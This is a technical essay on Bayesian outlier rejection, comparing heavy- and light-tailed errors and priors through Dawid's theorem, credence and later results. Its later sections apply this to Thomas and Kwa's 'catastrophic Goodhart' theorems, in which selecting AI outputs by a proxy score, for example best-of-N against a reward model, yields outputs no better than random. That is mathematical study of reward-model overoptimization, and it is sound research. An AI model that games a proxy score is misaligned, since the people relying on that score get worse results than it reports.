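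GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, opposed giving to whichever charity has the highest calculated expected value and proposed a Bayesian adjustment that combines each estimate with a prior. One advantage it claimed was protection against "Pascal's mugging", in which someone claims that a donation has a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit. Critics objected that a normal prior on the effectiveness of charities would also lead donors to disbelieve a few true claims, since it would have practically ruled out historical successes such as the eradication of smallpox.

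Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagined running randomised trials of two thousand health interventions. Each intervention's quality V has a standard normal distribution, and its measured performance U is V plus noise. The expected quality given U is U/2 if the noise is also standard normal, and U/10 if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 3.

Neyman then supposed that we don't know how noisy each trial was. If half the trials have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3, a performance of 2 implies an expected quality of 0.60, but a performance of 4 implies only 0.53, since the higher result probably came from one of the noisier trials. For performances well above 4, the expected quality rises again because no trial has a standard deviation above 3. But if the standard deviation follows a log-normal distribution, which allows occasional very large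 values, the expected quality peaks and then doesn't rise again. In Neyman's example it peaks at 0.57, or about the 72nd percentile, for a performance of about 2.8. Neyman's model uses de Finetti's idea of a separate unknown variance for each measurement, but with a different distribution for the variances.

The conclusion depends on a normal distribution for quality, which some readers rejected. When Neyman posted *How much do you believe your results?* on an effective altruism forum, Karthik Tadepalli argued in the comments that the best interventions are orders of magnitude better than the average one. If the best is ten standard deviations above the mean, a normal error of ordinary size barely changes our estimate of it. He added that the error in a trial should be approximately normal because of the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations tends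 towards a normal distribution if their variance is finite. The error also shrinks as the trial gets larger, and he saw no reason to think that the noisiest trials are orders of magnitude noisier than the average.

On this view, quality has the fat tail and the spectacular results are the ones to trust. Jan Christian Refsgaard made a similar point in the comments on Neyman's post. He said that a Cauchy distribution fits the standardised effects in a large database of medical trials very well, and concluded that we should shrink small effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all.

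Neyman replied to Tadepalli that the noise has a heavy tail because we are uncertain about its standard deviation. A clean, well-designed experiment on a representative sample gives a good estimate of the standard error, but he thought real studies are rarely so clean. A commenter called Jotto999 went further about speculative causes, arguing that above some unknown point, the odds that the advocates are confused or exaggerating should rise faster than the value they claim, even when their individual arguments are hard to fault.

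The central limit theorem supports Tadepalli only for sampling error, which depends on who happened to enroll in a trial and how they happened to respond, and which averages out over many participants. Enrolling ten times as many people would not shrink the error from an analyst who entered a dose in the wrong units or a team that fabricated its data. Even if such errors affect one study in a thousand, they can determine the tail of X, since sampling error contributes almost nothing that far out. So the better the study's procedures, the stronger Tadepalli's case. For a rough calculation with several guessed inputs, the error could easily have the heavier tail.

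In a later review of the post, Neyman raised a different objection to applying his own model, distinguishing noisy measurements from partial ones. Suppose a study measures a programme's short-term effects perfectly but doesn't measure its long-term effects, which are independent of the short-term ones and average zero. The best estimate of the total effect is then the measured effect, with no discount. The true value is the score plus something unknown, the reverse of U = V + X, where U is the score and V the true value. Neyman thought that speculative interventions mostly suffer from partial measurement, so the best-looking ones may still be better than well-tested alternatives, though he said he hadn't thought this through very far. His argument works only if the measured part is accurate, and Jotto999 had complained that it often isn't.

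### Evidence that would decide it

Fabien Roger, another commenter, simulated Neyman's set-up with various distributions and found that the top results are untrustworthy when noise has the fatter tail and trustworthy when quality does. When the two distributions were the same, the expected quality was half the performance, as symmetry requires. His results confirm the mathematics, but simulations can't settle the dispute because which case applies to real interventions is an empirical question.

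Collecting more scores of the same kind is only limited help, because exchanging the distributions of V and X leaves the distribution of their sum U unchanged. A heavy tail in a list of trial results could therefore come from either V or X. Refsgaard's argument avoids this problem by assuming that each trial's reported standard error measures the size of its noise, so any further spread must come from real effects. Neyman disputes this assumption.

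Repeated measurement can show whether a heavy tail comes from the errors or the true values. If two teams independently measure the same intervention, their scores are V + X₁ and V + X₂. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the true value V and leaves the difference in errors, X₁ − X₂. If large differences are common, the errors have a heavy tail. If the two scores nearly always agree, even for interventions with extremely good results, the heavy tail must belong to the true values.

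Repeating the measurements with the highest scores would be most efficient, because the rival models' predictions differ most for those. After a first score of 6, a second measurement should usually be near 0 if the prior is normal and the errors are Cauchy, and near 6 if the prior is Cauchy and the errors are normal. The second team should use different methods and data where possible. If two studies use the same faulty conversion table, their results will agree, and the shared error will look like a large true value.

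Researchers can also measure something with a known effect. If they compare two groups that received the same treatment, V is 0 and the entire score is error, so many such comparisons show the tail of X directly. Evidence about V can also come from outside the scores. In the comments on Neyman's post, Charlie Steiner suggested that arguments for the plausibility of very powerful interventions provide such evidence. A good reason to think that some future technology could have an enormous effect justifies a heavier tail for g before anyone has measured anything. But that reason can't rely on the same extreme estimate, or we would be counting the score twice.

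## How much heavier the error tail must be

Dawid's third condition requires more of the prior than a lighter tail. Suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with d degrees of freedom, and the prior for the true value V is a Student t with d′. Then k(v) grows like |v|^(d+1) while the prior density g(v) falls like |v|^(−(d′+1)), so their product behaves like |v|^(d−d′). The condition requires this product to have a finite integral, which is possible only if the exponent is below −1, so d′ must be greater than d + 1.

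If d = 2 and d′ = 2.5, the prior has the lighter tail, but Dawid's theorem doesn't apply because d′ exceeds d by less than 1. Later statisticians found that the posterior distribution returns to the prior even without this margin of 1, although the posterior mean does need the margin to return to the prior mean.

### Credence

In 1990 O'Hagan introduced a scale for comparing tails. If a density falls like |y|^(−c) far from its centre, its credence is c, so lower credence means a heavier tail. A Student t with d degrees of freedom has credence d + 1, which gives the Cauchy credence 2. The normal density falls faster than any power of |y|, and Andrade and O'Hagan give it infinite credence. They describe credence as how far we are prepared to believe one source of information rather than another when the two conflict.

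An instrument that is usually more precise can still have lower credence. Suppose one thermometer has Cauchy errors with a scale of 0.1 degrees and another has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If their readings are half a degree apart, the estimate will be close to the first reading, because that thermometer is usually more precise. If they are 30 degrees apart, the estimate will be close to the second, because a normal error of 30 standard deviations is practically impossible.

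O'Hagan's definition covers densities that behave like an exact power. In 2006 Andrade and O'Hagan extended it to regularly varying densities, which satisfy

f(λy) / f(y) → λ^(−c) as y → ∞, for every λ > 0

For these densities, doubling the distance from the centre eventually divides the density by 2^c. The definition allows an extra slowly changing factor, so a density that falls like (log y)/y³ still has credence 3. A skewed density can have different credences on the left and right.

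This makes the theory easier to apply, since checking one limit is simpler than finding the supremum in Dawid's k(v). But for a quantity like V, Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem still requires the prior's credence to exceed the error's by more than 1, which for Student t densities is the same margin as Dawid's.

### Removing the margin

The margin comes from a step in Dawid's proof that is stricter than necessary. k(w) is the strongest evidence any score could give for a true value of w over a true value of 0. When w is large, the score that most favours a true value of w is close to w itself, so k(w) is roughly f(0)/f(w). Andrade and O'Hagan credit O'Hagan's 1979 paper with a bound of this form, in which k(w) is at most a constant divided by f(w). Given this bound, Dawid's condition holds whenever the area under g(v)/f(v) is finite.

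The integral of g(w) k(w) uses the most favourable score for each w, but we observe only one score. With Cauchy errors, a score of about 20.05 favours a true value of 20 over 0 most strongly, by 402 to 1. A score of 10 favours neither value, yet Dawid's bound still uses 402.

Desgagné and Angers (2007), in *Conflicting information and location parameter inference*, avoided this by bounding the integral for one score at a time. For suitable error densities, they proved that the posterior returns to the prior if

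g(v) / f(v) → 0 as v → ∞

The ratio no longer needs a finite area. For Student t densities it behaves like v^(d−d′), so any d′ greater than d is enough.

Their error densities must be flat far out, as in Dawid's theorem, and must also have a log-convex tail, meaning that the logarithm of the density falls less and less steeply with distance. For a Student t error with d degrees of freedom, the logarithm falls at a rate of (d + 1)r/(d + r²) at distance r, which is also the formula for a measurement's effect on the estimate. Both begin to shrink at r = √d, so the tail is log-convex beyond that distance. The normal density doesn't have a log-convex tail because its logarithm falls more and more steeply.

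Log-convexity helps because it makes uneven splits of a score more likely than even ones. Suppose a score u is the sum of a true value w and an error u − w. If both have log-convex tails, the product of their densities is largest when w is near one end of the range, so the middle, where both parts are large, contributes little to the integral. Desgagné and Angers add a condition that limits the density of an even split, which lets them bound the whole integral.

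This theorem covers some useful error densities that regular variation excludes, such as the one proportional to e^(−√|x|), which falls faster than any power but more slowly than any exponential. With this error density and a standard normal prior, the expected true value given a large score u is about 1/(2√u). For a score of 100 that is 0.05, compared with 0.02 for Cauchy errors. The model still rejects large scores, but the expected true value approaches 0 more slowly as the score grows.

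To compare tails of this kind, Desgagné and Angers use p-credence, which Angers had introduced in 2000. It describes a tail by four numbers, γ, δ, α and β, for which the density is approximately proportional to

e^(−δy^γ) y^(−α) (log y)^(−β)

The heavier of two tails is the one with the smaller value of the first parameter on which they differ, in the order γ, δ, α, β. For a Student t, γ and δ are 0 and α is the ordinary credence. Any tail with γ below 1 meets Desgagné and Angers's conditions on the error density.

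Andrade and Omey (2013), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, gave a result for single scores that doesn't mention log-convexity. They assume that the error density is flat far out and subexponential. Their version of the subexponential property uses densities instead of probabilities:

∫ f(w) f(u − w) dw / f(u) → 2 as u → ∞

The numerator is the density of the sum of two independent errors.

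The proof shows that the denominator of Bayes' theorem, ∫ g(w) f(u − w) dw, is approximately f(u) when u is large. Because g/f tends to 0, for any small ε there is a distance A beyond which g(w) is less than ε f(w). For w between −A and A, f(u − w) is close to f(u), so this part of the integral is close to f(u) times the prior probability of that range, which is nearly 1. In the rest of the integral, g(w) is less than ε f(w), so the subexponential property limits this part to about 2ε f(u). Since ε can be as small as we like, the denominator divided by f(u) tends to 1, and the posterior tends to the prior, as in Dawid's proof.

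Andrade and Omey looked beyond regular variation because power-law tails can cause problems with moments and with the convergence of Bayesian simulation methods. An error density like e^(−√|x|) has finite moments of every order and still allows a model to reject outliers.

Andrade and Omey also proved a result for tails of comparable size, where far out g is c times as high as f for some positive constant c. The denominator is then approximately (1 + c) f(u), so the posterior density at any fixed v tends to g(v)/(1 + c). The remaining probability, c/(1 + c), belongs to true values close to the score. If the prior and the errors are both Cauchy but the prior is twice as wide, then c = 2, and an extreme score has a two-thirds chance of being genuine. They also state that a group of outliers is rejected completely under this condition, but their own denominator implies only partial rejection.

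### Why the mean needs more

If the prior has a lighter tail than the error, the probability that an extreme score u comes mostly from a large V is about g(u)/f(u), as in the earlier example of a growing posterior variance. Here g(u) is approximately the density of reaching u through a huge true value and an ordinary error, and f(u) is approximately the density of reaching it through an ordinary true value and a huge error. For Student t densities, the probability falls like u^(d−d′).

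When V is the large part, it is close to u. This possibility therefore contributes about u times its probability to the posterior mean, which is proportional to

u × u^(d−d′) = u^(1+d−d′)

The probability vanishes as u grows if d′ is greater than d, but the contribution to the mean vanishes only if d′ is greater than d + 1. Desgagné and Angers's theorem has a matching condition for the posterior average of any function w(V). The prior average of w(V) must be finite, w(v) g(v) must stay bounded, and w(v) g(v)/f(v) must tend to 0. Setting w(v) = v gives the condition for the mean. The variance also involves the average of V², for which d′ must be greater than d + 2.

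Dawid's main condition was thus stricter than the posterior distribution requires, but in the Student t case it was exactly as strict as the mean requires. For priors with d′ between d and d + 1, which only the later theorems cover, the posterior distribution returns to the prior, but its mean does not return to the prior mean.

If d = 2 for the error and d′ = 2.5 for the true value, both with scale 1, then f(x) is about x^(−3) and g(v) is about 1.8 v^(−3.5) for large x and v. The ratio g(u)/f(u) is therefore about 1.8/√u for large u. In the table, the two probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

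| Score u | Chance that V is the large part | Posterior mean of V |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18% | 1,800 |

If 1,000 items each have a score of a million, about 998 have ordinary true values, distributed almost exactly as they would be if nobody had scored them. The other two are worth about a million each, so the average for all 1,000 is about 1,800. As the score rises, items with such high values become rarer, but their value rises faster than their number falls, so the average grows without limit while the posterior median returns to 0.

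Which of these facts matters depends on the decision. Someone judging a single item should expect to be disappointed. A fund that can buy thousands of such items might do very well, because it cares about their total value and can afford many failures. Thomas and Kwa's theorem about AI systems concerns a mean, so it too needs such a margin.

The high mean would be hard to verify, though. Someone who inspected 100 items with a score of a million would find no valuable ones about five times in six. The mean also depends heavily on d′, and would return to 0 if d′ were 3.5. Telling these two priors apart would require reliable observations of extremely large true values, which are rare under either.

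If d′ is exactly d + 1, the contribution to the mean approaches a constant as the score grows. With d = 2 and d′ = 3, the chance that a large score u is genuine is about 3.3/u. Multiplying by u gives a contribution of about 3.3, so the mean settles there instead of returning to 0. Double exponential errors also limit the influence of a large score, but they shift the whole posterior by a fixed amount. Here almost all of the posterior returns to the prior, and the mean stays near 3.3 because of a vanishingly small chance that the true value is enormous.

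The full range of behaviour for errors with d = 2 is as follows.

| Prior d′ | Chance that V is the large part | Posterior mean of V |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | tends to 1 | grows like u |
| 2 | tends to ½ | equals u/2 |
| 2.5 | falls like u^(−0.5) | grows like u^(0.5) |
| 3 | falls like u^(−1) | tends to 3.3 |
| 4 | falls like u^(−2) | tends to 0 |

The posterior distribution and the posterior mean behave differently only when the two tails are close. If the errors have a density proportional to e^(−√|x|) and the prior has a density proportional to e^(−2√|v|), then g/f falls like e^(−√v), which is faster than any power of 1/v. Multiplying it by v therefore makes no difference in the limit, and both the posterior distribution and its mean return to those of the prior.

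### Several observations

The densities of independent observations multiply. If one falls like |v|^(−c₁) and another like |v|^(−c₂), their product falls like |v|^(−(c₁+c₂)), so the credences of observations that agree add up. As two groups of observations move further apart, the posterior eventually follows the group with the larger total credence, and the prior counts as one more source of information. In the example of six measurements with d = 5, the five that agree have a total credence of 30, compared with 6 for the sixth.

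Desgagné and Angers credit O'Hagan's 1979 paper with studying outliers within a sample, and his 1990 paper with basing outlier rejection on credence. The rule about totals therefore comes from the 1990 paper. Desgagné and Angers proved a version of the rule for p-credence, in which the outliers can move away at different rates and in different directions.

In one example, a portfolio manager asks ten experts to predict the next day's return on a stock index. The manager's own prior is an eleventh source. All eleven have Student t densities with d = 10 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1, so each has credence 11, and the total credence of agreeing sources depends only on how many there are.

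In the first case, ten sources are between −2 and 2 while the eleventh moves away. The eleventh source's effect on the estimate grows until that source is about 3 from the centre, then shrinks to zero. If five sources move away together and six stay near 0, the five also lose their influence, but if six move away together and five stay, the posterior moves with the six.

Five sources near 0 can still determine the estimate when there are six outliers, if the outliers disagree with each other. Desgagné and Angers put four outliers to the right and two equally far to the left. At a distance of 4, the outliers have almost their greatest effect, and the estimate is 0.9. As the distance grows further, the estimate returns to 0 because the five central sources are the largest group that agrees, even though they aren't a majority.

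In these examples, the posterior mean is as robust as the posterior distribution. Its robustness requires the larger group's total credence to exceed the smaller group's by more than 1, and here the totals can differ only by multiples of 11. The same holds whenever every source has the same Student t tail, since each extra source adds d + 1 to its group's total.

When the prior has a different tail from the observations, the total credences can be closer. O'Hagan and Pericchi give the example of a prior with credence 9 and a group of agreeing Cauchy observations, each with credence 2. The prior outweighs four observations, which have a total credence of 8, but a fifth raises the total to 10, which is enough to outweigh the prior.

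With four observations, the prior's credence of 9 exceeds the observations' total of 8 by exactly 1, so the posterior distribution returns to the prior as u grows but the posterior mean does not. The return can also be extremely slow. Suppose the prior is a Student t with d = 8, the four Cauchy observations are all at u, and every scale is 1. The odds that V is near the observations rather than near 0 are then about 4,400/u. At u = 100, the odds favour the observations by 44 to 1, even though their total credence is smaller. The odds favour the prior only when u is greater than about 4,400, and the posterior mean eventually settles at about 4,400 too.

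If the prior is half as wide, the figure of 4,400 falls to about 17, because the tail of a Student t with d = 8 is proportional to the eighth power of its scale, and 2⁸ is 256. The credences determine which group prevails once the conflict is large enough, but how large it has to be depends on the scales. An analyst with a conflict at a distance of 20 or 100 should therefore compute the posterior instead of relying on the total credences.

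Some of the theorems also have stricter conditions than the totals suggest. When several observations are outliers, Andrade and Omey's general results compare them with the prior alone, without counting the observations that agree with it. For Student t errors and k outliers, the prior must have d′ greater than k(d + 1). Desgagné and Angers's theorem also counts the agreeing observations, so it covers many datasets where the prior is vague.

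### One unknown variance for all the measurements

Credences add in this way only if the observations are independent once we know V. De Finetti's model meets this condition because each measurement has its own unknown variance. But suppose the errors are normal and all n measurements share one unknown variance, as they might if they came from one instrument. If one measurement shows that the variance is large, it is large for all the others too.

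We can use the same gamma distribution as before for the precision λ. There is now only one λ, so we multiply the n normal densities together before averaging over it. The result is proportional to

(d + Σ(uᵢ − v)²)^(−(d+n)/2)

where u₁ to uₙ are the measurements. With a separate variance for each measurement, we would instead have a product of n factors, each proportional to (d + (uᵢ − v)²)^(−(d+1)/2).

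The sum of squares in the shared-variance formula equals S + n(ū − v)², where ū is the average of the measurements and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. Since S doesn't depend on v, the formula as a function of v is a single Student t curve centred on ū, however the measurements are spread out. The curve has only one peak, so the model accepts or rejects all the measurements together, as if they were one source of information at ū, and can't follow one group while rejecting another.

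In the example of six measurements, a shared variance with d = 5 and a very wide prior for V gives an estimate of 5.5, the same as in the normal model with a known variance. The 95% interval, however, widens from (4.7, 6.3) to (−0.9, 11.9). The outlier increases the uncertainty about everything in the model. With separate variances, the estimate was 1.57.

A shared variance also changes the group's credence from n(d + 1) to d + n, because the expression above falls like |v|^(−(d+n)). Each measurement still adds 1, but d counts only once because there is only one unknown variance. For six measurements with d = 5, the credence is 11 instead of 36.

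A shared unknown variance can reverse the result of a conflict between the prior and the data. In O'Hagan and Pericchi's example, five independent Cauchy observations have a total credence of 10, which outweighs a prior with credence 9. If the five observations instead share one unknown variance, with d = 1, their total is only 6, and the prior outweighs them. Nine such observations would be needed to reach a total of 10.

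## From one surprising score to selecting the highest scores

Dawid's theorem concerns what we should believe after seeing one surprising score. A developer who generates many outputs and keeps the ones with the highest scores has a slightly different question, which is how good the kept outputs are on average. If the developer keeps every output that scores at least t, the answer is

E[V | U ≥ t]

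the mean true value V among the outputs whose score U passes the threshold. Stricter selection is worthwhile only if this mean rises with t.

Thomas and Kwa worked out the limit of this mean in two posts in 2023. The second, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the proofs, and Kwa and colleagues restated the results as Theorems 5 and 6 of a 2024 paper. Most of that paper instead models optimization as training with a penalty for moving too far from the starting system, which Kwa and colleagues consider more realistic than a threshold. They suggest that the threshold could describe an agent that picks at random among the actions it finds acceptable.

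### Two limits

The tail functions F̄_X(t) and F̄_V(t) are the chances that the error X and the true value V, respectively, exceed t. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Theorem 5 adds two conditions. The error must be subexponential, and for some power p greater than 1,

t^p F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) → 0 as t → ∞

So the chance of a huge true value has to fall faster than the chance of a huge error, by more than a factor of t. (A footnote in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* points out that slightly less is enough. A factor of t(log t)², for example, would do.) Under these conditions,

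E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

Outputs that pass an extremely high threshold are then no better on average than outputs picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. If

F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) → 0 as t → ∞

and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞. The condition means that, far enough out, one more unit of error is almost impossible to get. Normal errors satisfy it, and so do errors that can never exceed some fixed size.

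In this model, selection can't make the average V lower than it would be under random choice, even when the outcome is called "catastrophic". To prove this, Thomas and Kwa first suppose that the error is known to be x. Passing the threshold then means that V is at least t − x, and learning that V is at least some number can't lower its expected value. This is true for every x, so it is also true on average.

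### Why the benefit disappears

The proof of Theorem 5 starts from Bayes' theorem, with "the score is at least t" as the evidence. If the true value is v, the score passes when the error is at least t − v, so the density of V among the selected outputs is proportional to g(v) F̄_X(t − v). Dividing by F̄_X(t) gives

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v g(v) Q(v) dv / ∫ g(v) Q(v) dv, where Q(v) = F̄_X(t − v) / F̄_X(t)

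If Q were 1 everywhere, the right-hand side would be the prior mean. Dawid's proof used the same step, with the density ratio f(u − v)/f(u) in place of Q.

Kwa and colleagues then choose a distance h(t) that grows with t, but so slowly that moving a distance h(t) along the tail of X barely changes F̄_X. With Cauchy errors, h(t) = √t works. At a threshold of 10,000, this distance is 100, and F̄_X changes by about 1% between 9,900 and 10,000. They divide the possible true values into four ranges.

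If v is below −h(t), Q is less than 1, and V takes such values so rarely that they contribute almost nothing to its mean. If v is between −h(t) and h(t), Q is close to 1, so selection barely changes the distribution of V there. Nearly all of the prior mean comes from this range.

If v is between h(t) and t − h(t), the score passes only if the true value and the error are both fairly large. For a subexponential error, a large sum almost always has one large part, so this combination is rare even among the outputs that pass.

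Finally, v may be above t − h(t), in which case the true value comes close to passing by itself. These outputs could raise the mean a great deal because each is worth about t or more. Their total contribution, relative to F̄_X(t), is about

[t F̄_V(t) + ∫ F̄_V(v) dv] / F̄_X(t), with the integral from t to infinity

and the required gap between the tails sends both terms to 0. If F̄_V were smaller than F̄_X by exactly a factor of t, the first term would stay at 1 and the mean would not return to the prior mean.

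The published argument has a gap in the case where the true value and the error are both fairly large. It bounds the probability of that case and then multiplies by t, the largest value V can take there. Most true values in that range are much smaller than t, so this overstates their contribution, and the resulting bound need not go to 0 if h(t) grows slowly. We can repair the argument by weighting each true value by its size, which replaces g(v) with v g(v). The calculation for true values near t shows that this weighted density has a much lighter tail than the error. The textbook lemma that Kwa and colleagues rely on then gives the result directly, so the theorem is correct as stated.

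### Averaging Dawid's result

The outputs that score at least t are a collection of outputs with exact scores u, where each u is t or more. If p(u) is the density of scores, then

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ E[V | U = u] p(u) du / ∫ p(u) du, with both integrals from t to infinity

This is a weighted average of the posterior means for single scores. Suppose those posterior means tend to the prior mean as the score grows. Then for any tolerance ε, all of them are within ε of the prior mean beyond some score. If t is beyond that score, the average includes only those posterior means, so it is also within ε of the prior mean. Any theorem showing that the posterior mean tends to the prior mean therefore implies the conclusion of Theorem 5 for the same V and X.

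With a standard normal V and Cauchy errors, the posterior mean for a large score u is about 2/u. Averaging over all scores above t gives about 1/t, half the value at a score of exactly t. The average is lower because many selected scores are far above t, where the posterior mean is smaller. The chance of exceeding t falls like 1/t, so about half of the scores above 100 are also above 200. With normal errors, nearly all the selected scores would be just over 100.

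For the posterior mean, Dawid requires ∫ |v| k(v) g(v) dv to be finite, which is a stricter condition than Theorem 5 requires. Suppose V and the error have Student t distributions with d′ and d degrees of freedom, respectively. Since k(v) grows like |v|^(d+1), the integral is finite only if d′ > d + 2. Desgagné and Angers's 2007 condition requires only d′ > d + 1.

But we can also get to d′ > d + 1 by applying Dawid's method directly to the threshold, replacing the error density f with the tail function F̄_X throughout his proof. F̄_X is flat far out if X is subexponential, and his regularity condition holds automatically because a tail function never rises. In place of k(v) we need the largest value of F̄_X(t − v)/F̄_X(t) over all thresholds t. For Student t errors this grows like v^d instead of v^(d+1), since the chance of exceeding y falls one power more slowly than the density at y. The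 integral for the mean is then finite whenever d′ > d + 1. So with this substitution, the 1973 argument proves all of Theorem 5 for Student t distributions.

The averaging argument doesn't work in reverse, because the average can converge even if the posterior means for single scores don't. Suppose the error is always a positive whole number, equal to n with probability proportional to 1/n³, and V is equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½. A score of 1,000.3 means that V is exactly 0.3, and a score of 1,000.7 means that V is −0.3. The posterior mean keeps swinging between −½ and ½ however high the score gets. But outputs that score at least 1,000 include nearly equal numbers of high and low true values, so their mean true value is about 0.00025. Theorem 5 covers this example, but Dawid's theorem doesn't. The same thing would happen if the error had a density with narrow peaks at the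 whole numbers.

### The premises compared

The table sets out what three of the theorems require before the mean returns to the prior mean.

| Theorem | Evidence | Condition on the error | Gap between the tails | Student t case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid, 1973 | U = u | density, flat and regular far out | ∫ \|v\| k(v) g(v) dv is finite | d′ > d + 2 |
| Desgagné and Angers, 2007 | U = u | density, flat and log-convex far out | v g(v)/f(v) → 0 | d′ > d + 1 |
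| Theorem 5, 2024 | U ≥ t | tail function, subexponential | t^p F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) → 0 for some p > 1 | d′ > d + 1 |

We can check the last entry against Theorem 5. F̄_V falls like t^(−d′) and F̄_X like t^(−d), so the ratio in the theorem behaves like t^(p+d−d′). This goes to 0 for some p > 1 exactly when d′ − d > 1. The margin is therefore the same in both literatures, although one compares densities and the other tail functions.

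Andrade and Omey use the error distributions closest to those in Theorem 5. But they require the density version of the subexponential property, which is stricter, and they condition on the exact values of large observations. Their result for a single score covers the posterior distribution but not its mean.

The results in both literatures require some smoothness in the tail as well as heaviness. In an exercise in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the error equals 2^n with probability 2/3^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true value V is standard normal. This error is heavy-tailed, since the chance of exceeding y falls roughly like y^(−1.6). But the chance drops by a factor of three at each power of 2 and is constant in between. If the threshold t is slightly above a power of 2, an output with that power as its error can still pass if V is large enough to cover the gap, so the selected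 outputs have a mean true value of up to 0.44. If t is midway between two powers, V hardly affects which outputs pass, and the mean is almost 0. As t increases, the mean keeps oscillating between these values and has no limit. The subexponential condition excludes this kind of error, as does Dawid's flatness condition for densities.

### Very light tails, and the exponential case

The proof of Theorem 6 compares outputs with low and high true values. For any number c, an output with V below c needs an error of more than t − c to pass the threshold t, while an output with V above c + 1 can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t grows, this one-unit difference eventually outweighs everything else, including how rare values above c + 1 were to begin with.

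Suppose V and the error X are both standard normal and t is 20. Before selection, values of V below 3 are about 30,000 times as common as values above 4. But an output with V below 3 needs an error above 17 to pass, while an error above 16 is enough when V is above 4, and errors above 16 are about 16 million times as common as errors above 17. Among the outputs that pass, V is therefore at least 490 times as likely to be above 4 as below 3. The same argument works for every c, so the mean of V among the outputs that pass exceeds any number we choose once t is large enough.

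O'Hagan's 1979 result, that a model with normal errors never rejects an outlier, is the closest older counterpart to Theorem 6. Theorem 6 covers many more error distributions and gives the size of the effect in the limit, whereas a model that doesn't reject an outlier could still change its estimate only slightly. O'Hagan's result covers more distributions for V, including a V that can't exceed 1, whose mean can't go to infinity. For normal errors, the two results differ little. As the score grows, normal errors keep shifting probability towards higher true values, so if V has no upper limit, its posterior mean goes to infinity. The average of that mean over all scores above t therefore also goes to infinity as t grows.

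Kwa and colleagues describe Theorem 6 as generalizing a result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which covered normal and bounded errors. The limit does not show how fast the expected true value grows. If V and the error are both normal, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the expected true value grows without limit but is only about 1% of the score.

Neither theorem covers double exponential errors. The ratio F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) tends to 1 for a subexponential error and to 0 under Theorem 6. For a double exponential error with scale 1, it equals 1/e at every positive t. If e^V has a finite mean, the density of V among the selected outputs tends to the same limit as for a single high score, so the influence of selection is bounded too. When V is standard normal, its mean among the selected outputs again tends to 1.

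The limit also depends on V. The mean tends to ⅔ if V is double exponential with scale ½, but grows like t/2 if V has scale 1, like the error. Kwa and colleagues classify double exponential errors as light-tailed, so light-tailed errors aren't always safe when optimization means selecting above a threshold. They do acknowledge that their threshold results need slightly stronger assumptions than heavy and light tails.

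### A test with a finite number of draws

No developer can raise a threshold to infinity, so Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N, a common procedure that generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They drew V and X independently, let N range from 1 to 65,536, and repeated each trial 100 times. V had a standard deviation of 2 and was either normal or Student t with d′ = 10. The errors had a standard deviation of 1, except in one case where it was infinite, so most of the ordinary variation in the scores reflected true value.

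With normal errors, the true value of the winner rose steadily with N. With Student t errors (d = 3 or 5) or log-normal errors, it usually rose at first and began to fall when N was between 100 and 1,000. The exception was the case with d = 5 for the errors and d′ = 10 for the true values, where the peak came only near the top of the range of N. With Lévy errors, which have infinite variance and a tail that falls only like y^(−½), selection never raised the true value noticeably above zero.

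Kwa and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their theorems, but Theorem 5 does not cover one of the combinations. A log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power, so a Student t true value has the heavier tail even with d′ = 10. In the limit, selection should therefore favour V. The simulation showed a decline instead because it used far too few draws to approach that limit. If the logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of 1, a huge V becomes more likely than a huge error only at scores that occur less than once in 10⁶⁰ draws. For any practical N, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier over the range that N draws can reach.

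### Suspiciously good news

In the April 2026 version of the essay with the web page tests, Cunningham connects outlier rejection to everyday judgements. A lower price means better value until the item is suspiciously cheap. Each impressive detail in a biography raises our opinion of its subject until we begin to doubt the biographer. Cunningham argues that good news becomes bad news beyond a certain point in such cases because the noise has a fatter tail than the signal.

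One of the examples works the other way round, because the real effect has the heavier tail and the bias can't get very large. If people who take a drug have a 5% higher rate of birth defects, the difference probably reflects who takes the drug, whereas a 500% higher rate is probably caused by the drug. Cunningham cites the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's figure that chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at about 200 times the rate of workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils. No plausible difference between the two groups other than their exposure would explain a gap that large.

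Cunningham also gives a way to see where the turning point is, using a result called Tweedie's formula. If V is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and p is the density of the scores, then

E[V | U = u] = −σ² × (slope of log p at u)

The expected true value falls with the score wherever log p is convex, meaning that it is flattening out. Anyone who knew that V was normal could therefore use the scores alone to find the point where a higher score starts to lower the expected true value. With normal errors, a higher score never lowers it, because the slope of E[V | U = u] equals the posterior variance of V divided by the error variance, which is never negative. Cunningham lists a further case in which the error is normal and a higher score does lower the expected value of V, but this result rules it out.

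For web page tests, Cunningham thinks real effects have a fatter tail than the random variation among users, but mistakes in running the test have a fatter tail still. We can use a simple version of this to see how much selecting scores above a threshold differs from judging a single score. Suppose real effects and sampling error each have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and one test in 100 is misconfigured, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 50 points. All three distributions are normal with mean 0.

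| Measured gain | Mean real effect at exactly this gain | Mean real effect at this gain or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 2.18 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

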